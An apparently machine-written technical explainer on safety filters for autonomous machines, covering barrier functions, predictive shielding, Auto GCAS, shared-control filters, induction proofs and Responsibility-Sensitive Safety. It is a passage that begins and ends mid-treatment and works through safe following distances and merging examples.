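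Checks at fixed intervals can also miss a collision that happens between checks. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the filter tests the predicted path only at points a tenth of a second apart, the car can hit a pedestrian between two points that are both free of collisions. Testing at closer points makes a missed collision less likely, and adding a large enough margin to the required distance ensures that the filter misses none. If the distance between car and pedestrian can change by at most L metres per second and the points are Δt seconds apart, a margin of L·Δt/2 is enough. For this car and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the margin is 1.08 metres with points a tenth of a second apart and 11 centimetres with points a hundredth of a second apart.

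Barrier functions have a similar problem, because the filter computes an action at one moment and the machine continues it until the next update. For example, a robot may be allowed to approach a wall at a speed of up to α(h), where h is its distance from the wall. If α(h) = 20h, the robot may travel at 10 metres per second when it is half a metre away. With ten updates a second, it could travel a metre between updates and so hit the wall. In their proof for barrier functions, Hsu and colleagues require α(h) to be less than h/Δt, where Δt is the time between updates, so that the robot cannot reach the wall before the next update.

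### When the optimiser finds no solution

A quadratic program may have no solution, for example when people approach a robot from opposite sides and each barrier condition requires it to move towards the other person. This cannot happen inside the safe set of a valid barrier function, because by definition some available action satisfies the condition. If there is no solution, either the state has left the safe set or the designer combined several conditions without proving that the robot can satisfy them together. The solver may also run out of time or fail for numerical reasons.

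If its solver fails, a predictive filter can continue the plan from its last successful cycle, since that plan leads to the terminal safe set. Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can I join you?*, use a simpler rule for a group of humanoid robots that make room when someone joins them. After a solver failure, the robots receive a command to stop. This is a reasonable emergency measure, but a moving robot can't stop instantly, and nobody has proved that the command is a safe fallback.

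Zhang and colleagues simulated eight situations in which a researcher steered an outside robot, which stood in for a person, toward or through the group. The filter eliminated all collisions with walls and other obstacles. But in a crowded room with five robots, the group's members still collided with the outsider in 1.45% of the recorded frames, compared with 1.72% without the filter. Between updates, the filter treated the outsider as standing still, so in effect its set of allowed human actions contained only that one, but the outsider moved. Each situation used a single recorded run, so the percentages are rough.

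*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026) tested five filters under worse conditions, on a simulated humanoid that had to reach a target among stationary obstacles. Four of the filters avoided all collisions among 5 obstacles, but all five had collisions among 15. Noisy distance measurements and late data also changed the results. The filter that performed worst among the densest obstacles had the fewest collisions when data arrived late, so a ranking under one condition did not hold under another.

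In some runs, the optimiser repeatedly failed to find a solution, but Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened or how many collisions it caused. They studied one task with few repetitions, which is too little evidence to tell which type of filter is best. Still, their results show that theoretically sound filters can fail when the robot has too many constraints to satisfy or its measurements are wrong.

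### When a person gives the commands

When a pilot or driver replaces the task policy, the guarantee holds whatever that person commands, because the filter tests every command before it reaches the machine. But the guarantee covers only commands that pass through the filter. A pilot annoyed by the interventions may switch the filter off. A driver who feels the steering wheel move may pull against it, and if the wheel is mechanically linked to the tyres, that force reaches the car unchecked. Drivers who trust the filter may also pay less attention, which becomes dangerous in situations it does not cover. A designer can therefore ignore the operator's commands when proving safety, but has to consider how the operator will react to being overridden.

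### Late intervention in the F-16

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot shows how much this can influence a design. Hobbs and colleagues rank its main requirements as doing no harm first, then not interfering with the pilot, then preventing collisions. They consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance, though it seems odd for a safety system.

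Auto GCAS continually simulates a fallback manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. If the path meets the margin, the system carries out the manoeuvre and holds it until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one optimised for each situation, and pilots recognise it from their training.

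To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and to start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system does not interfere. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time.

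Acting this late leaves little room for error, but frequent false alarms could be worse. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where reopening unnecessarily is a minor nuisance but failing to detect a person is serious.

To avoid doing harm, the system also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it relies on has failed. With faulty data about which way is up, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. These choices make the system more acceptable but leave some situations unprotected.

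The 2016 rescue came less than two years after the system entered service on the F-16. Rescues show that the manoeuvre works when the system triggers it. Estimating how many crashes the system prevents would also require counting those that happened when it was off, was inactive or acted too late.

Air forces are extending the use of Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler, to reduce accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry asked the US Air Force to speed up installation. The Taiwanese newspaper article *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026) says that the United States released new flight software for testing in July. Israel's F-16s will also receive the system,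 according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Early corrections in a racing simulator

The racing-simulator study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested the opposite approach, in which the filter makes small corrections early. One group of drivers had no filter, and another had a "last-resort" filter that took over just before the car left the safe set. The third group had the new "human-centred" filter, which adjusted the driver's steering and pedals slightly at first and more strongly as the danger grew.

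The new filter uses a learned function Q(x, u) that estimates how far the car can stay from failure if it takes action u in state x and then drives as safely as possible. The value of a state is the score of its best action:

V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u).

In each cycle, the filter chooses the action closest to the driver's that does not let this margin shrink too quickly. It is a minimal-change filter with a barrier condition, but it compares actions directly by their scores, so it needs no equations for the car's motion. Q was trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, Assetto Corsa.

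The researchers recorded how often drivers left the track or collided and how abruptly the car moved, and asked participants about comfort, satisfaction and their sense of control. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas's summary for Princeton University, reports that the new filter prevented failures at least as well as the last-resort filter. With the new filter, the car also moved more smoothly, and drivers felt more in control and were more satisfied.

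These results support early corrections in a task where the driver is constantly near the limit, but they need not contradict the experience with Auto GCAS. A racing driver may trigger the filter at every corner, so the abruptness of each intervention matters. For a fighter pilot, who should almost never trigger it, it matters more that the system waits until an alert pilot would have acted, because earlier corrections would interrupt low flying that the pilot has under control.

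The comparison between filters has limits. Each participant drove with only one arrangement, so the ratings come from different people, and nobody risked injury in the simulator. The study also does not show whether drivers would learn to rely on gentle corrections after months of use.

### When the assistance itself is unsafe

In the F-16 and the racing simulator, the filter corrects the person, but sometimes the automation needs correcting. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system repeatedly intervened based on faulty sensor data, with catastrophic results.

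They study aircraft in which the pilot's command and the automation's command add up:

u = u_pilot + u_auto.

The filter changes only u_auto and is designed to keep the pilot's workload between two limits. It measures workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of the rate at which that command changes. The upper limit prevents overload, while the lower one keeps the pilot involved, since a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

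In an earlier method by the same researchers, the filter calculated these limits from the actual flight, which let the limits adapt to the task but also let faults shift them. Faulty assistance changes how the aircraft moves, the pilot reacts, and the filter adjusts its limits to the disturbed flight. When Uzun and Yildiz simulated a slowly growing error, the limits moved with it and the filter continued to let the faulty commands through. They call this *safety drift*. The filter kept the system inside its limits throughout, but staying inside them no longer showed that the system was safe.

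The new filter runs a second simulation of how the pilot would fly without assistance, and derives the workload limits from it. Another barrier function keeps the real flight close to the simulated one. The optimiser always has a solution, because switching off the assistance satisfies every condition.

Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. They introduced four faults, in which the assistance drifted, froze, acted in reverse or was 35 times too strong. Without the filter, these faults increased the tracking error by 8% to 77% compared with the pilot flying alone. With the filter, the error ranged from 13% lower to 11% higher. When the assistance worked correctly, it reduced the error by 30% without the filter but by only 13% with it, because the filter kept the flight close to what the pilot would have done alone.

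The tests used only a simulated pilot, which follows a fixed equation. The filter uses the same equation to predict unassisted flight, so its prediction is exact. A real pilot may tire or change tactics, so the filter would have to rely on an approximate model, and its workload limits would be only as reliable as that model.

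## Proving by induction that the system stays safe

Each check by a filter covers a single action. To conclude that the system never fails, the designer has to prove that every check leaves the system in a state from which the filter can protect it again. The usual method is induction. The designer picks a condition J on the state, known as an *invariant*, and proves three things:

1. The system starts in a state that satisfies J.
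2. From any state that satisfies J, the filtered system moves to another state that satisfies J, whatever allowed action the person takes.
3. No failure state satisfies J.

For the robot on the line, suppose the person takes at most two steps per turn. J can then require a gap of at least 1 at speed 1, 4 at speed 2 and 8 at speed 3, with no minimum gap at speed 0. The filter allows a speed only if the next state will satisfy J even if the person takes two steps. Otherwise, it reduces the robot's speed by 1.

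A robot that starts at rest satisfies J. If the filter passes a speed, the next state satisfies J because the filter has just checked it. If the filter slows the robot instead, the next state also satisfies J, because the minimum gaps J requires are the smallest from which the braking fallback works. A moving robot that satisfies J has a gap of at least 1, so it has not failed.

### Why "no collision yet" does not work

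The simplest candidate for J is the condition that the system is not in a failure state. This holds at the start and excludes failure by definition, but a system can satisfy it on one turn and violate it on the next. The robot has not failed when it is moving at speed 3 with a gap of 3. It slows to speed 2, which leaves a gap of 1 even if the person stands still. On the next turn it can slow only to speed 1, and the gap falls to 0 while it is still moving.

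A filtered robot that starts at rest never gets into that position, so "no collision yet" always holds for it. Induction can't prove this directly, because the induction step has to work from every state that satisfies J, including states the robot never reaches. The designer therefore proves a stronger condition that also rules out the states that lead to a failure. This condition may need more than one case, as it does if the proof relies on other drivers braking when they must.

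### The general theorem

Hsu and colleagues state one theorem from which they derive the guarantees of several types of filter. Let π_fb be the fallback policy and Ω_fb the set of states from which it avoids failure forever, whatever the allowed disturbances. The monitor assigns a number Δ(x, u) to each action u and accepts the action if the number is not negative. The action that the filter finally carries out is φ(x, u). The theorem has two conditions:

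- If Δ(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not a failure and f(x, u, d) lies in Ω_fb for every allowed d.
- If Δ(x, π_fb(x)) ≥ 0, then Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every u.

The monitor accepts an action only if the fallback would work afterwards. Whenever the monitor accepts the fallback, the filter carries out an action that the monitor accepts. By the theorem, if the monitor accepts the fallback in the starting state, the system never fails, whatever the task policy proposes.

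The two conditions are not enough to complete the induction. The monitor accepts the fallback at the start, so the filter carries out an accepted action and the next state lies in Ω_fb. The fallback would therefore work from there. But repeating the argument requires the monitor to *accept* the fallback in the new state, and the conditions allow it to reject harmless actions, which may include the fallback.

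The robot on the line is moving at speed 2 with a gap of 8. The monitor accepts the fallback, and it also accepts speed 2 because the next gap will be at least 4. The person then takes two steps, which reduces the gap to 4. Slowing to speed 1 would be safe, but suppose the monitor's approximations are so coarse that it rejects every action. The condition on φ applies only when the monitor accepts the fallback, so it no longer limits the filter. The filter could then let the task policy speed up to 3 and still satisfy both conditions, and the robot would fail as soon as the person took a step.

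*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) supplies the missing condition. If the monitor accepts an action, it must also accept the fallback in every state that could follow. Borquez and Fisac describe this condition as implicit in the original theorem, which Fisac co-wrote. The induction then works if J is the condition that the monitor accepts the fallback.

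The designer can also close the gap by having the filter apply the fallback after every rejection, even if the monitor rejects the fallback too. J is then the condition that the state lies in Ω_fb. Accepted actions lead to states in Ω_fb. The fallback does too, because if it avoids failure forever from the current state, it also does so from the next one. A wrong rejection then reduces performance but not safety. Bajcsy and Fisac restate the theorem for AI systems that interact with people. Their filter replaces a rejected action with one that passes the check, such as the fallback, so the designer still has to specify what happens if nothing passes.

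### Which filters close the gap

A filter with an exact value function V meets the added condition. An accepted action leads only to states where V is non-negative, and from there the fallback, which always takes the best action, keeps V non-negative.

A valid control barrier function h also meets it if the filter updates often enough. An accepted action leaves h non-negative at the next update, and some available action then satisfies the barrier condition. In their proof, Hsu and colleagues define the fallback as the action that raises h fastest. The filter normally just solves an optimisation problem, so it may have no such action ready when the solver fails, unless the designer has programmed one.

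A filter that simulates the fallback meets the condition if it computes the forward-reachable sets exactly. The sets it predicts from the new state then lie inside those it predicted one step earlier, so the fallback passes the check again. With approximate sets this may not hold, since a new box can extend outside the old one. The version that Hsu and colleagues analyse is still safe, because it switches to the fallback after every rejection. Their filter for a robot in an unmapped building is also safe, because it brakes after every rejection and the known free space in which the robot has to stop can only grow.

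Filters that plan a new backup in each cycle have to keep the old one. Park and colleagues note that their basic safety argument covers only the steps at which their sampling filter accepts the proposed action. For the other steps, the proof relies on the stored backup. The filter has no backup before the first action, so it must accept that action.

A learned value function may violate both of the theorem's conditions and the added one. The network can assign a positive value to a state even though every action from there leads to a state with a negative value. Applying the fallback after a rejection does not fix this, because the filter may already have used the network's values to accept an action that took the system out of Ω_fb.

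*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the method to requirements other than avoiding failure, such as keeping one condition true until another is met. Its filter intervenes only when an action would make the requirement impossible to satisfy. This guarantees that the system satisfies the requirement if every "until" has a deadline. Without a deadline, the system could remain able to reach its goal forever but never reach it.

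### The safe distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, is a well-known application of induction to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that test driving cannot establish the level of safety they want. They put the risk of a fatal crash at one in a million per hour of human driving and aim for a risk a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even a billion hours without a fatal crash would leave doubt, because a car with exactly the target risk has a 37% chance of driving that long without one.

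Their simplest case is a single lane in which one car follows another and neither reverses. The follower travels at speed v₁ and the leader at v₂. The follower may take up to ρ seconds to respond, and it may accelerate at up to a during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The leader brakes at no more than B. The safe distance is

d = max{ 0, v₁·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v₁ + a·ρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B }.

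The first two terms inside the braces add up to the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the distance the leader travels while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the leader covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. The result depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the leader:

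| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| No limit (it may stop instantly) | 65.4 m |

Hasuo (2022) quotes the same accelerations with a response time of 0.3 seconds in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the method for logicians and software researchers. The shorter response time reduces the distance at 20 metres per second from 40.4 to 34.1 metres.

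If the designer assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8, a follower at the minimum distance is 8.3 metres too close. In the worst case, it hits the leader at about 8 metres per second. The follower could still avoid the crash by braking harder than b, the minimum the rule requires, which Hasuo describes as comfortable rather than emergency braking. Braking at 4.8 m/s² instead of 4 would be enough here, but the proof no longer covers this situation.

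### Proving that the follower never hits the leader

Let x₁ be the position of the follower's front bumper and x₂ that of the leader's rear bumper. The invariant J consists of two inequalities:

x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/2b ≤ x₂ + v₂²/2B.

The second inequality requires that the follower stop behind the leader if the follower brakes at b and the leader at B. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the follower needs 50 metres to stop and the leader 25, so the gap must be 25 metres. The rule requires a gap of 40.4 metres before the follower may drive freely, so the follower can use up the other 15.4 metres during its response time without violating J.

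The follower checks the distance at least every ρ seconds. Suppose that the distance is at least d, so the follower may drive as it likes until the next check. By then, its stopping point is at most

x₁ + v₁·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v₁ + a·ρ)²/2b.

Because x₂ − x₁ is at least d, this is no further along the road than x₂ + v₂²/2B, the leader's stopping point at the time of the check. That point cannot have moved backwards since then, because it moves at the rate v₂·(1 + a₂/B), where a₂ is the leader's acceleration, and this rate is never negative as long as the leader brakes at no more than B.

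If the distance is less than d, the follower must brake. Its stopping point moves at the rate v₁·(1 + a₁/b), where a₁ is its acceleration. When the follower brakes at b or harder, this rate is zero or negative, so its stopping point does not advance. The leader's stopping point does not retreat, so the inequality between them still holds.

It remains to prove that the cars cannot pass through each other before they stop. If they touched, x₁ would equal x₂, and the second inequality would reduce to v₁²/b ≤ v₂²/B. Since b is smaller than B, the follower would then be slower than the leader, or both would be at rest. Either way, the distance between them could not be shrinking, so the follower cannot hit the leader.

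The formula relies on b being smaller than B. Suppose a follower at 20 metres per second brakes at 10 metres per second squared, while a leader at 10 metres per second can brake only at 2.5. Both need 20 metres to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower is faster at first and gains 6.7 metres on the leader before their speeds match. If it starts less than 6.7 metres behind, it crashes, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's.

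In their own proof, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the drive into episodes rather than individual control cycles. Each episode begins at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the follower responds as the rule requires until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may start again only at a safe distance, so the next episode also begins at a safe distance, and no crash can happen in between.

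When several cars are nearby, the follower can compute a separate acceleration limit for each one and obey the lowest. These limits never conflict, because each one only requires the car to accelerate less or brake more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would change if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front, and the proof would have to treat all the vehicles together.

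### Proofs checked by computer

A missing condition can go unnoticed in a proof on paper, as it did in the general theorem. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They modelled driving as a loop in which the cars choose their accelerations and then move for up to ρ seconds. To prove such a loop safe, the user supplies an invariant, and the prover requires the three parts of the induction listed at the start of this section.

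An algorithm can in principle decide the resulting inequalities, but here it would have taken too long, so Strauss and Mitsch split the proof into smaller lemmas that match each term of the safe distance with a term in the equations of motion. They proved that cars travelling in the same direction do not collide, and that cars approaching each other in one lane do not collide if both brake. If two cars approach at 20 metres per second each and both brake at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 130.8 metres, using the earlier values for the other quantities.

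They also proved that the safe distances cannot be shorter. If the cars start any closer, some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a crash. A designer who wants cars to follow more closely therefore has to change an assumption, for instance by requiring a faster response or harder braking.

The proof covers every controller that stays within the rule. Strauss and Mitsch showed how to prove that a specific controller follows the rule and how to translate it into Python without losing the guarantee, although their translation proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They left sideways movement for later work. Such a proof covers only the model given to the prover. The preprint of their paper omits ρ² from the acceleration term and gives the follower's speed where the invariant should have the leader's, so anyone reusing the formulas should start from the original versions.

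*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) verifies the switching as well as the driving rule. The car has to pull over and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. An unverified controller drives it, a simple verified controller acts as the fallback, and a decision module switches between them. In Event-B, the designer starts with a coarse model and adds detail in stages, and the software lists what needs proving at each stage. The main requirement here was to prove that every possible event preserves the invariant.

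For the final stretch, the invariant is that the remaining distance is at least v²/2b. Kobayashi and colleagues found the condition the decision module needs while trying to prove that switching preserves this invariant. The unverified controller may keep control only if the invariant would still hold after two cycles of full acceleration, because it will control the car for one more cycle before the module can act again. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, brake at 4 and have half-second cycles. It could stop in 12.5 metres if it braked now, but in two cycles it could reach 12 metres per second and cover 11 metres, and it would then need another 18 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the fallback unless at least 29 metres remain.

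Kobayashi and colleagues had to complete all the proofs by hand, because the software's automatic provers were too weak for models with real numbers. They assume that other vehicles keep a constant speed throughout the manoeuvre, which is a much narrower assumption than the one in the car-following proof. Their model leaves out perception errors, and they suggest adding a safety margin to allow for them.

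### Checking that reality matches the model

A machine-checked proof can still rest on a false assumption about the road. Strauss and Mitsch detect this with a tool called ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into an arithmetic test on two successive sets of measurements. The test raises an alarm if no behaviour that the model allows could lead from the first set to the second. ModelPlex derives the formula for the test in advance, so the car only has to evaluate it.

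For car following, the test always requires both cars' accelerations to lie within the assumed limits. When the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the follower must also be braking at b or harder, or have stopped. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to brake. The alarm went off at that step, when braking would still have prevented the crash that followed. A simulated crash without an earlier alarm would point to a mistake in the model.

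The car can check its own action before taking it, but it can check the leader's only afterwards. Suppose the model assumes braking of at most 6 metres per second squared, and the leader brakes at 8. Over a tenth of a second, the leader's speed falls from 20 to 19.2 metres per second, when the lowest speed the model allows is 19.4. With exact sensors, the alarm goes off at once. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the true fall could have been only 0.6, so the car has to wait another tenth of a second to be sure. By then it may already be too close to the leader for the guarantee to hold.

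*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also derives its monitor automatically from a verified controller and applies a fallback whenever the monitor rejects an action. Users normally supply the fallback, but a solver can search for an action that meets the controller's conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends monitoring the age of sensor data, the uncertainty of the state estimate, the difference between predicted and actual motion, and whether the machine can carry out the filter's commands.

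In simulated racing, Borquez and Fisac found that a cautious safety filter handled an error in its model better than a permissive one. The cautious filter let the safety margin shrink by at most 8% per step, and the permissive one by up to 55%. A learned driving policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with either filter. The researchers then lowered the track's friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filters' model. The policy now crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter but still completed all 60 with the cautious one.

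They also tested a filter that became more cautious when the policy's surroundings looked unfamiliar. It completed all 60 laps on the slippery track, half a second per lap faster than the cautious filter. Changing the level of caution while driving does not affect the proof, because at every level the filter carries out only actions the same monitor accepts. But the filter could not detect the loss of friction. It slowed down at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and friction happened to matter most there.

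### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

RSS proves only that a car will not be to blame for a crash, and critics can object that this does not rule out crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can guarantee never to be in an accident, since other vehicles can always drive into it. They aim for a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. One of their rules also requires a car to prevent an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when it would not be to blame.

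Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end all crashes, but thinks it can help decide who is liable. Each car follows the rules and relies on the others to do the same. The proof rules out a crash if everyone follows the rules, so after any crash at least one party must have broken one. This would give manufacturers a clearer limit on their liability. But Hasuo's argument that the car itself behaves responsibly is informal, because principles such as not cutting in recklessly have no exact definition.

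Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply to the objection by describing a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher limit on the leader's braking makes the assumption true more often but makes the car more defensive. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic. They therefore want regulators to set the values.

The objection applies to every robust filter, since none covers actions outside the allowed set. It is stronger against RSS because RSS bases the allowed set partly on what drivers *ought* to do. Such a standard may settle who is at fault, but the number of crashes depends on what drivers actually do. If the rule assumes the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², a car following at 32 metres is not at fault when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², although another 8.3 metres would have prevented the crash. A manufacturer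 that chose the limit itself would benefit from setting it low, because its cars could follow more closely and it would be liable for fewer of their crashes.

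## A full example: a robot car that relies on other drivers to brake

The 2021 workshop paper *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, by Inala, Ma, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, specifies what a human driver will do to avoid a crash, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety specifies what a robot car may do in each traffic situation. The designer supplies one fallback for the robot and a set of emergency actions for the driver, such as braking. A filter computes which of the robot's actions are safe, so the designer doesn't have to write separate rules for merging, crossing and turning.

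If the robot car counts on other drivers to brake, its safety depends on them. According to Hsu and colleagues, many filters avoid this by treating other people as adversaries or as if they did not react at all. But relying on other drivers lets the car use gaps that a worst-case filter would rule out.

Suppose another driver is 30 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 metres per second, and the robot car needs 2.5 seconds to cross in front. If the driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, they reach the robot's path after about 2.2 seconds, so a filter that allows for such acceleration makes the robot wait. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes a shield of this kind, which must prevent a collision at a junction however the other car brakes or accelerates. If the filter instead assumes that the driver will brake at 2 metres per second squared or more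 when necessary, the driver can stop within 25 metres and the robot may go. If the driver were only 20 metres away, braking at that rate would not be enough, so the robot would let them pass first.

Inala, Ma and colleagues' *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the resulting guarantee *safety modulo fault*. The robot never crashes unless the other driver fails to do what a responsible driver would do, and then the blame reasonably falls on that driver. The 2021 version keeps the term but emphasizes blame less and presents the emergency actions as what the designer believes people will do.

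The researchers did not rely on a learned model of drivers, because people may drive differently in different regions and may act differently in a laboratory than on the street. Such a model may not allow for behaviour that is missing from its training data.

### Three assumptions about the driver

In each turn the robot acts first and the driver responds. The driver plans ahead, prepares for the worst that the robot might plausibly do, and plans again in the next turn. The score of a plan h₀, h₁, h₂, … is

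min over u₁, u₂, … in A of (r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …).

A is the set of actions the driver thinks the robot may take. The reward r_t measures how much the driver likes the outcome of turn t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less. The driver chooses the plan with the highest score and carries out its first action. The designer knows neither the rewards nor the whole of A, but makes three assumptions:

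1. The driver ranks avoiding a crash above everything else. A collision has a reward of minus infinity, so any plan that could end in one scores minus infinity, however much time it saves.
2. The driver anticipates the robot's fallback. If the fallback is gentle braking, then gentle braking is in A.
3. A driver who has no plan that is certain to avoid a crash takes some action from a known *backup set*, for example braking at 2 metres per second squared or more.

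Otherwise the driver may do anything. Someone in a hurry may accelerate towards the junction, as long as they can still stop if the robot brakes in front of them. Inala and colleagues note that the driver only has to pick a safe plan whenever one exists, not the best plan.

The third assumption was weaker in the earlier version, which required only that the driver *considers* at least one action in the backup set. Suppose the driver thinks the robot may either brake or speed up, and a crash is unavoidable if it speeds up. Every plan then scores minus infinity, including those that start with braking, so nothing in the model makes the driver prefer to brake. The 2021 version fixes this by assuming the driver takes a backup action anyway.

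Inala and colleagues acknowledge that real accidents contradict the model. A driver may fail to take a safe action, perhaps because they have not seen the other car, or the other car may do something the driver did not expect, such as cutting in.

### Simulating both cars until they stop

The filter has to check that an emergency would end safely if the robot and the driver took their backup actions. For this check, it uses the concept of a *safe equilibrium*, a collision-free state that does not change when the robot takes its fallback and the driver takes any action from the backup set. For two cars that brake, these are the collision-free states in which both are stopped.

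A state is *recoverable* if, when the robot takes its fallback in every turn, the cars reach a safe equilibrium within k turns and never collide, whichever backup actions the driver takes. The designer chooses k.

In each turn, the filter

1. works out the state that the robot's proposed action would lead to,
2. simulates k turns from there in which both parties take backup actions, using ranges wide enough to contain every possible outcome,
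3. passes the proposed action if no outcome in these ranges is a collision and both cars are at rest at the end, and
4. otherwise applies the robot's fallback.

This is model predictive shielding with a second party in the simulation. For example, suppose the robot wants to merge 10 metres ahead of another driver. After merging it would travel at 6 metres per second, and the driver behind is travelling at 8. The robot's fallback reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second. The driver's backup set contains every reduction between 2 and 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, each car travels at its current speed for one second and then changes speed. Positions are in metres from the driver's front bumper at the start:

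| Seconds | Driver's front bumper | Driver's speed | Robot's rear bumper | Robot's speed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 to 6 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 to 14 | 0 to 4 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 to 18 | 0 to 2 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 to 20 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 2 |

Both cars come to rest with at least 2 metres between them, so the filter lets the robot merge. It would reject any starting gap of 8 metres or less. It would also reject the current gap if the simulation covered only three seconds, because the driver's car might still be moving at the end.

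The ranges in the table include some outcomes that cannot happen. For example, a driver who has reached 14 metres after two seconds must have braked gently in the first second, so they cannot already be standing still. Ranges that are too wide only make the filter more cautious. In two dimensions, the ranges must also cover the driver's sideways position, since people may steer while they brake.

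A more serious weakness is that the simulated driver starts to brake immediately. A real driver who takes a second to react, and then brakes as gently as the set allows, needs 28 metres to stop instead of 20. In the example, this driver reaches the robot's bumper after three seconds, still moving at 4 metres per second. The proof does not cover this driver, because it assumes braking from the start. To include a reaction time, the designer could let the simulated driver keep their speed for up to a second, and add to the state how much of that second they have used. The merging gap would then have to exceed 16 metres.

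### Assuming less of the driver

The designer does not know exactly how people brake or what they expect of a robot, but can make cautious assumptions about both.

For the backup set, this means making it larger, which makes the third assumption more likely to be true because more ways of reacting satisfy it. But a recoverable state has to be safe against every sequence of actions from the set, so a larger set leaves fewer recoverable states. If the set in the merging example also includes slowing by only 1 metre per second every second, the driver may need 36 metres to stop, and the gap has to exceed 24 metres rather than 8. If it includes not braking at all, no state with a moving driver is recoverable, because the simulation never ends with both cars at rest.

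The cautious choice is to make A, the set of robot actions the driver anticipates, smaller. The robot's fallback has to come from this set, so a smaller set leaves fewer fallbacks. Suppose drivers in fact expect a car ahead to slow by up to 4 metres per second every second, but the designer relies on them to expect only up to 2. The robot then has to use a gentler fallback, which takes 12 metres to stop it from 6 metres per second instead of 8. If a queue is standing 10 metres ahead, the gentler fallback would not stop the robot in time, so the filter has to slow it earlier.

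Harder braking also makes the robot stop sooner in front of the driver behind, so with the harder fallback the merging gap must exceed 12 metres. The designer has to choose a fallback that leaves enough room both ahead and behind.

### Why the proof has two cases

The proof needs only one case when no other people are involved, because the fallback keeps the system among the recoverable states, as *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. This is no longer true once another driver is on the road.

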